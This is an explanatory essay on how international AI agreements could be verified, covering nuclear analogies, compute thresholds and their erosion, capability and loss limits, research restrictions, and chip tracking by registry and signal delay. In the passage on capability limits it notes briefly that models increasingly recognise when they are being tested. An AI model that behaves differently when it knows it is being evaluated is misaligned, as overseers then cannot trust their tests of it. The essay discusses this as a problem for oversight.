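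Research on how an international institution for AI should work remained sparse for some time. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a paper from August 2024, still left three questions to future work: what powers such an institution should have, how it should make decisions, and what should happen to a state that breaks the rules.

### Why there was so little

None of these works sets out to explain why the field was so small. The explanations below are inferences from what they contain.

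The shortage of people is visible in the acknowledgements. Shavit thanks Baker and Brundage, Baker thanks Shavit, and Mittelsteadt thanks Brundage. Three of the four works have a single author. Two of the same people also co-wrote a much fuller study with five authors, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Money is harder to judge, because the papers give no budgets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still listed research funding among the open challenges in 2025, so it was probably scarce two years earlier. The shortage of people itself needs explaining, however. The 2020 report had dozens of expert contributors, some of them employed by OpenAI, Google and Intel, and it is unclear why so few of them went on to work on agreements between states.

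Researchers may have done little work on AI verification partly because governments had not asked for it. At their May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, G7 leaders called for international discussions on AI governance and for making national approaches compatible, according to the communiqué quoted by Bryson, an academic whom Germany had nominated as an expert to the Global Partnership on AI. Some ministry may still have commissioned verification research, but the earlier work suggests that researchers studied what diplomats were already discussing. States had been discussing a ban on autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, while nobody was holding comparable talks about training runs. Mittelsteadt chose to write about drones because so many proposals concerned them.

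In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Enforcing this required officials to stop shipments, but not to check what buyers did with their chips. Shavit suggested that verification might make some of the restrictions unnecessary, if the US and Chinese governments could agree on permitted uses and check them. Neither government had taken up the idea.

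There was also no agreed rule to verify. Shavit had to keep the design open to limits on computing power, training data, training methods or test results. Baker invented two example rules, one of which would halt a training run once the model became too good at cyberattacks. The problem remained in 2025, when Baker and colleagues pointed out that a limit on operations might fail to address the danger even if inspectors verified it perfectly. They also found that much of the work is the same whatever the rule, because inspectors have to establish which models, data and code a data centre has really used. Engineers could have started on that without waiting for a treaty.

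Immature testing only partly explains why so little verification work existed in 2023. It was a serious obstacle to any rule about what a model can do. Shavit noted that researchers could not reliably predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) still described the science of evaluation as being in its early stages. But counting the chips in a building does not require a good test of a model.

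Who owned the hardware probably mattered more. Brundage and colleagues observed that even large AI laboratories mostly rented their computing power from cloud companies. An academic with a clever design could not change the software built into Nvidia's chips or walk into a data centre to test the design. Competing companies also had to be careful about cooperating, since American courts have refused to accept safety as an excuse for restricting competition. Still, private ownership cannot be the whole explanation, because private companies run many nuclear power stations and governments make them admit inspectors. The AI companies that wanted an IAEA could have offered a building for inspectors to practise in, but OpenAI did not offer one in its post.

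The best-documented explanation is the preference for principles and national rules. Brundage and colleagues wrote their report because companies and researchers had adopted many ethical principles but few ways to check whether they were being followed. New rules also gave people who study AI policy plenty to work on besides designing an inspectorate. By 2023 the European Union was working on its AI Act, American senators had proposed a law on automated decisions, China had a register of recommendation algorithms, and the Council of Europe was drafting a convention on AI and human rights.

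The subject was also very new. As late as 2020, Brundage and colleagues reported that experts disagreed about whether large amounts of computing power were the key to progress in AI. Anyone who doubted that they were had little reason to design a system for counting chips. By the time ChatGPT had persuaded politicians that large models mattered and people were calling for an agency, the first serious attempts to work out how it might check anything were only months old. The newness of the subject and the absence of any negotiation seem the most convincing reasons for the lack of work, because more money alone would not have changed either.

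### Two ways to prepare

In the nuclear field, some scientists prepared verification methods long before diplomats needed them. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which brought together seismologists from both sides of the Cold War. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, and the group worked out how countries could pool their recordings to tell the two apart. It held large international trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995.

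The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996, twenty years after the group's first meetings. Scientists had already rehearsed much of the monitoring network by then, so the treaty's negotiators could specify it. The network now has about 300 stations, according to Baker, and has detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

The IAEA took the opposite course and was set up before most of its safeguards. Baker found that every strong system of nuclear verification grew out of a weaker one. Governments that would have rejected surprise inspections in the 1960s as an insult to their sovereignty accepted them later, once inspectors had a record of behaving well. But for two decades, this approach also left open the gap that Iraq exposed. Negotiators had partly assumed that intelligence agencies would find undeclared facilities and report them.

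The seismologists' example is attractive for AI because they could begin without a treaty or an agreed limit. But they had two advantages that AI researchers lack. Shock waves cross borders, so the seismologists could practise with instruments in their own countries without anybody's permission. Baker knew of no similar trace that a forbidden training run would leave outside the building. Rock also changes little in twenty years, whereas chip makers release new designs every year or two, and a method developed for one generation of chips may not suit the next.

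For AI, a mixture of the two looks best. Scientists from rival countries could agree on methods and test them before any treaty, as the seismologists did, but they would need permission from data centre owners to run the tests inside. Governments could then start with a modest measure, such as counting chips at declared sites, and add to it. Shavit and Baker recommended something close to this in the spring of 2023. A twenty-year timetable would be too slow, since OpenAI's founders thought superintelligence possible within ten years.

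### Would earlier research have changed anything?

The limits of verification shaped the 1963 ban on nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections of one another's territory. Scher and Thiergart think that good verification methods could also help bring about agreements on AI.

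There is stronger evidence that some verification was possible in 2023. Scher and Thiergart judged that the great majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research, but that physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. This takes no new technology, so governments could have asked for a trial in 2023, but the G7 leaders asked for discussions instead.

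On 13 June 2023, the day after Guterres endorsed the idea of an agency, CNAS's *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (2023) called it "likely a pipe dream" that countries could build such an institution fast enough to keep up with AI. It cited the history and poor state of nuclear arms control. With hindsight, Chatham House (2026), a policy institute in London, concluded that international governance of AI had failed because the present economics and politics of AI make coordination "close to impossible", and not for lack of foresight.

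Good preparation does not guarantee that a treaty will take effect. The test ban's monitoring network works, but the treaty has never entered into force because several of the countries that must ratify it have not done so.

So another five years of research would probably not have produced an AI treaty in 2023, but it might well have changed what governments asked for. A minister who could read the results and cost of a trial inspection would have had something more definite to propose than further talks. Research also matters after a shock. When governments strengthened the IAEA after the discovery in Iraq, Baker notes, the quickest improvements were those for which the agency already had legal authority. The measures that needed new ratifications took years longer, and fewer countries accepted them. Chatham House now advises states and companies to prepare for an AI crisis on similar grounds.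 Baker and colleagues made the technical version of this argument in 2025, writing that investment and trials would determine whether states in such a moment find "a few nascent options or many tried-and-tested technologies".

### Is the nuclear model the wrong one?

Other specialists thought the whole comparison was a mistake. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment published by Chatham House on 28 June 2023, Afina and Lewis objected that talk of AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons was distorting discussion of regulation. Ian Stewart raised a related objection in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that year.

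Critics of the nuclear model usually argue that anyone can copy software and no inspector can weigh it, that most uses of AI are civilian and harmless, and that AI does not depend on a hard-to-obtain material like plutonium.

The point about civilian use is the weakest. Nuclear technology is largely civilian too, and safeguards exist because the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. IAEA inspectors work in power stations and fuel plants. If anything, their experience helps here, since they have had to catch misuse without disrupting ordinary business or giving away commercial secrets.

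The usual reply on scarcity is that AI chips are the counterpart of plutonium. They are expensive, and data-centre operators buy most of them. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories in the world able to make chips with features small enough for efficient training. Baker considered the supply chain for advanced chips highly concentrated, and the sources and processing of uranium relatively spread out. This concentration might make chips easier to inspect than uranium.

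The reply holds for training but not for copied weights. Shavit conceded that people could run a copy of a forbidden model on consumer hardware, and that policing this would mean monitoring what they do on their own computers. Nuclear inspectors can still look for stolen plutonium years after the theft, but AI inspectors have to catch a violation while the chips are running, or soon afterwards from the chips' records.

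*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that nothing similar can yet show in advance that an AI system will do harm. This is a bigger problem for some rules than for others. Inspectors can physically count the chips in a data center, but an agreement that depends on whether the resulting model is dangerous will be much harder to verify.

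Secrecy may hinder verification even where the measurements are good. Lamberth and Scharre quote an argument about arms control in general, that openness can reassure a rival but also show it where to attack. A commentary in War on the Rocks applies this to AI and expresses doubt that better monitoring technology will solve the problem, because each additional assurance may expose something valuable. Baker answered that states had accepted comparable risks before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, and under a later treaty inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. Nobody knew in 2023 whether engineers could make an equivalent of that cover for a data centre.

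The nuclear model is therefore a reasonable guide to counting and inspecting hardware, but a poor guide to controlling finished models. It is least helpful for the first step, deciding how much material or computing power is too much. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium has lasted since the 1970s because the physics of a bomb stays the same. Any such figure for computing power "will always be a moving target", as the Peace Research Center Prague points out in a policy brief (PRCP, 2024).

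## Choosing a limit that can be measured

Inspectors need a quantity to check, and most drafters of AI limits have chosen training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. It is a proxy for the model's capability, because using more compute with the same methods usually produces a more capable model. Inspectors can also estimate it during training, before there is a finished model to test.

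Drafters mostly limit training rather than use because training takes far more hardware. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of only a few can run it. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch those small clusters too. Ordering the developer to delete the model would not be enough, because training leaves copies on many chips and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone.

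Barnett argues that a threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and any model that people can train below the limit is harmless. Large clusters make the rule verifiable. Its effect on the danger depends on what a model just under the limit can do, and inspectors cannot learn that by counting operations.

### Four proposed thresholds

Drafters agree much less on what the limit should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or for ways to verify them, and only four set a threshold. These four, all from 2025, are by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre, and Aaron Scher and colleagues. The thresholds above which they would ban training differ by up to a factor of a thousand.

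| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Licence or monitoring for runs above | Ban on computing speed above | Licence or monitoring for speed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^17 FLOP per second |
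| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^18 FLOP per second |

An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, so Miotti and colleagues would require a licence starting at the speed of about 100 chips, and Aguirre at the speed of about 1,000. Scher and colleagues would also ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Without that rule, a developer could improve a finished model in a run too small to be covered.

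The proposed limits differ this much because the people proposing them have different goals. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI from becoming more capable until it can be developed safely. A ban at 10^27 FLOP, by contrast, would allow larger models than most now on sale.

### From operations to chips and days

To apply a threshold, an inspector has to convert it into things that are visible in a building:

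total FLOP = number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a reasonable estimate of an H100's useful speed is 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40% of its maximum. At that speed, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and reach 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same calculation gives the other times below.

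| Chips (H100) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach the threshold for the strictest ban, probably longer than a covert project would wait, so Scher and colleagues can leave smaller clusters alone. But a cluster just under that size can pass 10^22 FLOP in less than three weeks. Owners must accept monitoring of runs that small, but the monitoring depends on them reporting themselves.

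A violator could also combine small clusters. Sixty-three clusters of 16 chips, linked over the internet, have about 1,000 chips in total and could in principle reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, though slow connections would delay them. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that a distributed training run would produce. These measures are more intrusive than inspecting a few large buildings, and a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

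A treaty would also have to define what counts as an operation. Chips work faster when they use shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the ratio is 4.4, according to Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong. An inspector who knows only how many chips a run used and on what dates has to assume the fastest format, and will overestimate the computation in many runs that comply with the limit.

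### How the limit goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. Then they took three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one method at several sizes, to see how much capability extra compute buys. Multiplying the compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points on average. Leading models had also been gaining 0.297 points a year that extra compute did not explain, so the compute needed for a given capability was falling each year by a factor of

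e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train now would take much less in three years:

10^25 ÷ 6^3 ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP

Training that takes 10,000 H100s a month would take 46 H100s a month. The compute needed to train the model would fall below the strictest ban's limit, 10^24, after about 15 months, and below the strictest monitoring limit, 10^22, in less than four years. By then, one H100 could train it in under ten months.

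The rate of progress is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mainly because the three Llama families yield different results, and Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Three years of threefold annual progress would reduce 10^25 operations to about 4 × 10^23, while sixtyfold annual progress would reduce them to about 5 × 10^19, which one H100 could do in a day and a half.

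Small clusters may also benefit less from algorithmic progress than large ones. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate of progress at every scale because they had no data to test this. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help little in small runs and more in large ones. In its invented example, one technique saves a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but three-quarters at 10^25. If many techniques are like this, the example of a single H100 training the model is too alarming.

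On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's training. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

The bans at 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped any of those models. They would have allowed models at the frontier, so they would not have halted progress even if every party complied. Such a ban might be fairly easy to verify, since a run of that size would occupy 100,000 H100s for most of a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 10,000 H100s less than ten months, in a data centre of about the smallest size that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find.

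Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point for regulation when it supported a Californian law on frontier developers, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, expected the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. McCandlish also wanted regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up AI research.

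The news alarmed some supporters of compute limits. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) called it really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Anthropic's figure covers most of its models, and the strongest may well have used more than 10^26. That correction is fair, but if training keeps getting more efficient, the problem is only postponed.

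A treaty could lower its threshold on a schedule, say by a factor of six each year. But negotiators would have to guess the right rate from a very wide range, and every cut would bring smaller data centres and more owners under inspection. It seems better to let a technical body revise the number, although governments would then have to accept limits they had not negotiated. Even a revisable limit would eventually fail if nothing slowed the research. Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip is ever enough to train a dangerous model.

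### Limiting what a model can do

A limit on tested capability would address the danger more directly. It would also cover models that improve by "reasoning" for longer when they answer, which adds nothing to training compute. In 2023 OpenAI's founders suggested limiting the yearly growth of capability, but there was no agreed unit for measuring it. The scale by Ho and colleagues is now a candidate, and the best models gained about 0.55 points a year on it.

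A single capability score would be a weak basis for a treaty, because it depends on how testers prompt a model and how much computing they let it use, and it hides differences between, say, coding and vision. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their method would notice a sudden acceleration. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but when nothing had changed it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

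A capability limit also requires inspectors to show that a model *cannot* do something. Failing a hard test is some evidence of this, but the tests have to stay hard. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, another LessWrong post, warns that such tests are becoming scarce, although companies use them to justify releasing models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. And inspectors would usually test a model only after it exists, when it may be too late to be sure of deleting it.

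In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) proposes a more modest use for these tests. If an agreement had frozen both compute and research, models should stop improving, so an unexplained jump in scores would be a reason to investigate, though not proof of a violation. The IAEA treats a shortfall of plutonium in much the same way.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests comparing developers by pretraining loss, a measure that falls between compute and tested capability. It shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Unlike a compute threshold, this limit would not loosen as training became more efficient. This matters because the loss of OpenAI's models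 has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

Loss can also miss large gains in capability that come after the first stage of training, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Radar Digital reported Kaplan's concern that developers would shift their effort to reinforcement learning and add to the safety risks.

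The figure would be hard to check. Companies split text into units of different lengths, so their losses per unit are not directly comparable, as Davidmanheim (2026) noted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. A developer could also deliberately make a model's loss look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on ordinary text. They expect auditors to catch such a crude trick but not necessarily a subtler one, and auditors would have to read the training code and data to look for manipulation. They still support the idea as one part of a wider agreement.

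### Limiting the number of chips

A cap on chips is probably the easiest rule to verify, because an inspector does not need to know what the chips are computing. Al Ramiah et al. and Scher et al. include caps on chip production in their proposals, while the speed limits proposed by Miotti et al. and by Aguirre restrict how much computing power can work together. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track all new AI chips, or stop their production, because only a handful of factories and suppliers can produce them.

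A speed limit can also largely replace a limit on training runs. If the speed limit of Miotti and colleagues applied to each cluster, it would allow about 10,000 H100s, which would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's would allow about 100,000, which could do so in 289 days. So only the stricter speed limit would make a separate ban at 10^27 FLOP nearly unnecessary.

But the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model, so a cap on chips low enough to prevent violations would also hold back ordinary services. Like a compute threshold, a cap also weakens as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, a fixed stock of chips can do six times as much after a year. A cap still gives governments time, and they can enforce it before anyone has a reliable way to tell one workload from another.

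### Limiting research

To stop the erosion, an agreement would have to slow the discovery of better methods. Scher argues that limits on compute and on research are both necessary, because progress in one can cancel restrictions on the other. According to Larsen and colleagues, if research continues under a cap, companies accumulate improvements they are not allowed to use, and AI can catch up very quickly if someone steals those improvements or the rules lapse.

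Restrictions on research might therefore do the most to keep a threshold meaningful, but they are the hardest to verify. About half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP, to develop. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size.

Several things make the task less hopeless. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need big clusters to test them. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough for inspectors to interview the most important. Scher's informal estimate is that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level if governments made the work a crime.

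Scher lists 28 measures, five of which are not verification in the usual sense, such as educating researchers about the rules. The most promising measures for secret projects are whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. The US financial regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could copy that scheme and add asylum for the informant's family. For known companies, Scher prefers software that reads their code and reports only possible violations to inspectors. Someone would have to make sure that the software reads all the code and that nobody can fool it.

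Inspectors could also review the code of every training run on a monitored cluster and look for methods that did not exist when the agreement began. A secret laboratory might discover a better method on a few hidden chips, but it could not use that method on the large declared clusters without risking detection. Inspectors would not need to find the laboratory for this check to work, but it would fail if the violator also had a large hidden cluster.

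An inspector would also need to know what the agreement forbids, which Scher deliberately leaves open. "General-purpose AI research" is much harder to define than a limit of 10^25 FLOP. One of Scher's examples of a narrower rule would limit code to 5% of a model's training data, to make the model less able to do AI research itself. Inspectors could check that percentage if they had a reliable way to prove which data a developer had used, but such methods are not ready. Badly designed restrictions could also hinder harmless work or give a government an excuse to spy on its critics.

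Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for research limits. A hidden project now needs chips and skilled people, and those people can reveal it. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a hidden project will need only the chips.

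## Tracking AI chips and finding undeclared data centres

Almost any limit on computing depends on knowing where the AI chips are. In 2023 Shavit proposed a register of who owns each chip, but nobody was keeping one. The United States had been restricting chip sales to China since 2022, but its officials could not reliably tell where chips went after the first export, as a technology fellow at the Institute for Progress explained in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The same article describes how smugglers used an Indian pharmaceutical company to move more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia in six months.

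Inspectors would have to track new chips from the factory and find the undeclared chips that owners already have. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track new chips well, they need to search for undeclared ones only once, when the agreement starts, because no new chips can reach a hidden site afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten also found that existing proposals contain much more about controlling known data centres than about either of these tasks.

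### From the factory to the buyer

Few companies can make a frontier AI chip. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors and does most of the advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. An inspectorate could therefore start by counting chips at a few plants.

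Counting chips at the factory is difficult because many processors come out defective. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 silicon wafers in a month and cuts 60 large processors from each, for a total of 600,000. If 60% of them work, it has 360,000 to sell. An inspector who misjudges that share by one percentage point would miscount by 6,000 chips, and 6,000 H100s could reach the strictest proposed limit on training, 10^24 FLOP, in about five days. Inspectors would therefore have to count the rejects too and watch the factory destroy them.

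Inspectors could make a second count at the packaging plant. Each processor needs several stacks of memory, which another company supplies, so inspectors could compare memory deliveries with finished chips, much as the IAEA matches one plant's shipments against another's receipts. After packaging, the chips are numbered, like sealed fuel assemblies, and the records should account for every one.

Companies have sometimes tracked chips by having employees watch a production run and travel with the crates to their destination, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, which calls this expensive and open to abuse. A registry would track chips through records instead. It would list each chip by serial number, and the seller and the buyer would both report every transfer.

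The United States already has parts of such a system. Exporters must file shipment details electronically before a shipment leaves. But *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that these filings show what a customer has received over time, not what it still has. Only data centres approved under a special scheme have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The paper proposes a central registry of chips' serial numbers and owners, run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

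The records get worse after the first sale. Customers buy from Nvidia, from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. American law still applies to a chip that a foreign company resells, but officials need that company's records and often its government's help. Avellar and Grunewald think tracing every transaction is infeasible, and they give checks on export documents their lowest effectiveness rating. A treaty would help here because the foreign governments would be parties to it and would have to provide reports themselves.

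A matching serial number also doesn't prove that a chip is genuine. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China, and alleged that non-working replicas with the right stickers had taken the place of the missing machines. Inspectors can guard against this by switching a chip on, because each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity without revealing the key.

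Inspectors can also ask for the chip. Under a scheme that Avellar and Grunewald describe, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners a day or two to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips have left the country would probably miss the deadline. The IAEA's sampling formula shows how few requests this takes. If a country has 100,000 registered chips and 1,000 of them have gone, the number needed for a 90% chance of requesting at least one missing chip is

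100,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/1,000)) ≈ 230

This would not disrupt the data centres much. In one American fleet of 1,056 chips, operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, they would replace 450 a year in a stock of 100,000. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake. The test also shows only that a chip was in the country, not which building it was in.

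### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

A cheaper method uses the speed of light. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

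If a chip replies within 1 millisecond, it is within about 100 km of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. If the reply arrives in 2 milliseconds, the chip is in or near Singapore.

A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays, so a chip in the next street may take 5 milliseconds to reply, which shows only that it is within 500 km. In practice the method needs many landmarks close to where the chips should be. The lobby group CAIS Action Fund puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

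Locating a chip to within 20 miles is usually enough to tell which country it is in, which is mostly what enforcing export controls requires. An inspectorate needs to know which building the chip is in. A circle with a radius of 20 miles covers more than 3,000 square kilometres and may contain dozens of data centres, so inspectors would still have to count the chips in person.

In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, judged in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that delay measurement was the most promising way to check where chips are. The method is far less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. Engineers have since built a rudimentary version for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald quote estimates of under $1 million to write the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. These sums are tiny compared with a chip maker's profits.

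They also say that the method does not cover the journey between factory and data centre, because a chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot reply. A skilled opponent may also be able to distort the measurements, they say, especially by gaining control of a landmark server. They still rate the method's effectiveness as high, the same as on-site inspections and return requests.

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen are more reserved in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026). They agree that delay checks backed by physical inspections are the most feasible system, and they prefer them to video inspections and to having chips mailed in. But they expect the checks mainly to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, and they think the method's significant shortcomings have received too little attention. They would make a single body responsible for knowing where each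 chip should be, even after it changes hands, and have an independent operator run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* rejects location tracking, arguing that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location reveals little by itself, since a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The first objection seems too strong, because automatic checks scale far better than visits. The second is correct, and finding out what a chip is computing takes different methods.

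### The state of the law and of Nvidia's software

By August 2025, American authorities had already secretly put tracking devices into some chip shipments that they thought likely to be diverted to China, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters. Tracking these shipments may catch a particular smuggler, but it does not locate the rest of the chips.

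The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would go much further. Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. It could choose delay checks, periodic on-site audits or other methods. The bill does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that could interfere with how the chip works.

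That March the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

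In July members of Congress moved to add the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China objected that the curbs threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three measures needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). He had not signalled support for them before (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). The measures were not yet law on 5 December. If the defence bill passes that month with the one-year deadline unchanged, the tracking requirement could start as late as December 2027.

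Laiba Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee's version could let the Commerce Department settle for "periodic" audits. These need not be a surprise, so an owner could prepare for each one. The criticism is fair, and the IAEA's Additional Protocol allows visits at 24 hours' notice or less to address much the same problem.

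Nvidia is introducing chip tracking before the law requires it. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. On 30 November 2026 it announced wider export-control programmes. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States. The software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, and it covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. Three days after the November announcement, its chief executive,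 Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

An AI agreement could reuse much of this technology, but it would need different rules about which chips are covered and who runs the servers. The American bill deals with chips abroad, and China would be unlikely to accept a treaty that left out chips in the United States or relied on measurements from servers that Nvidia runs and BIS supervises. Because landmarks have to be near the chips, the United States and China would each have to host servers that the other trusts. Neither the American bill nor Nvidia's announcement addresses that problem.

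### A second supply chain

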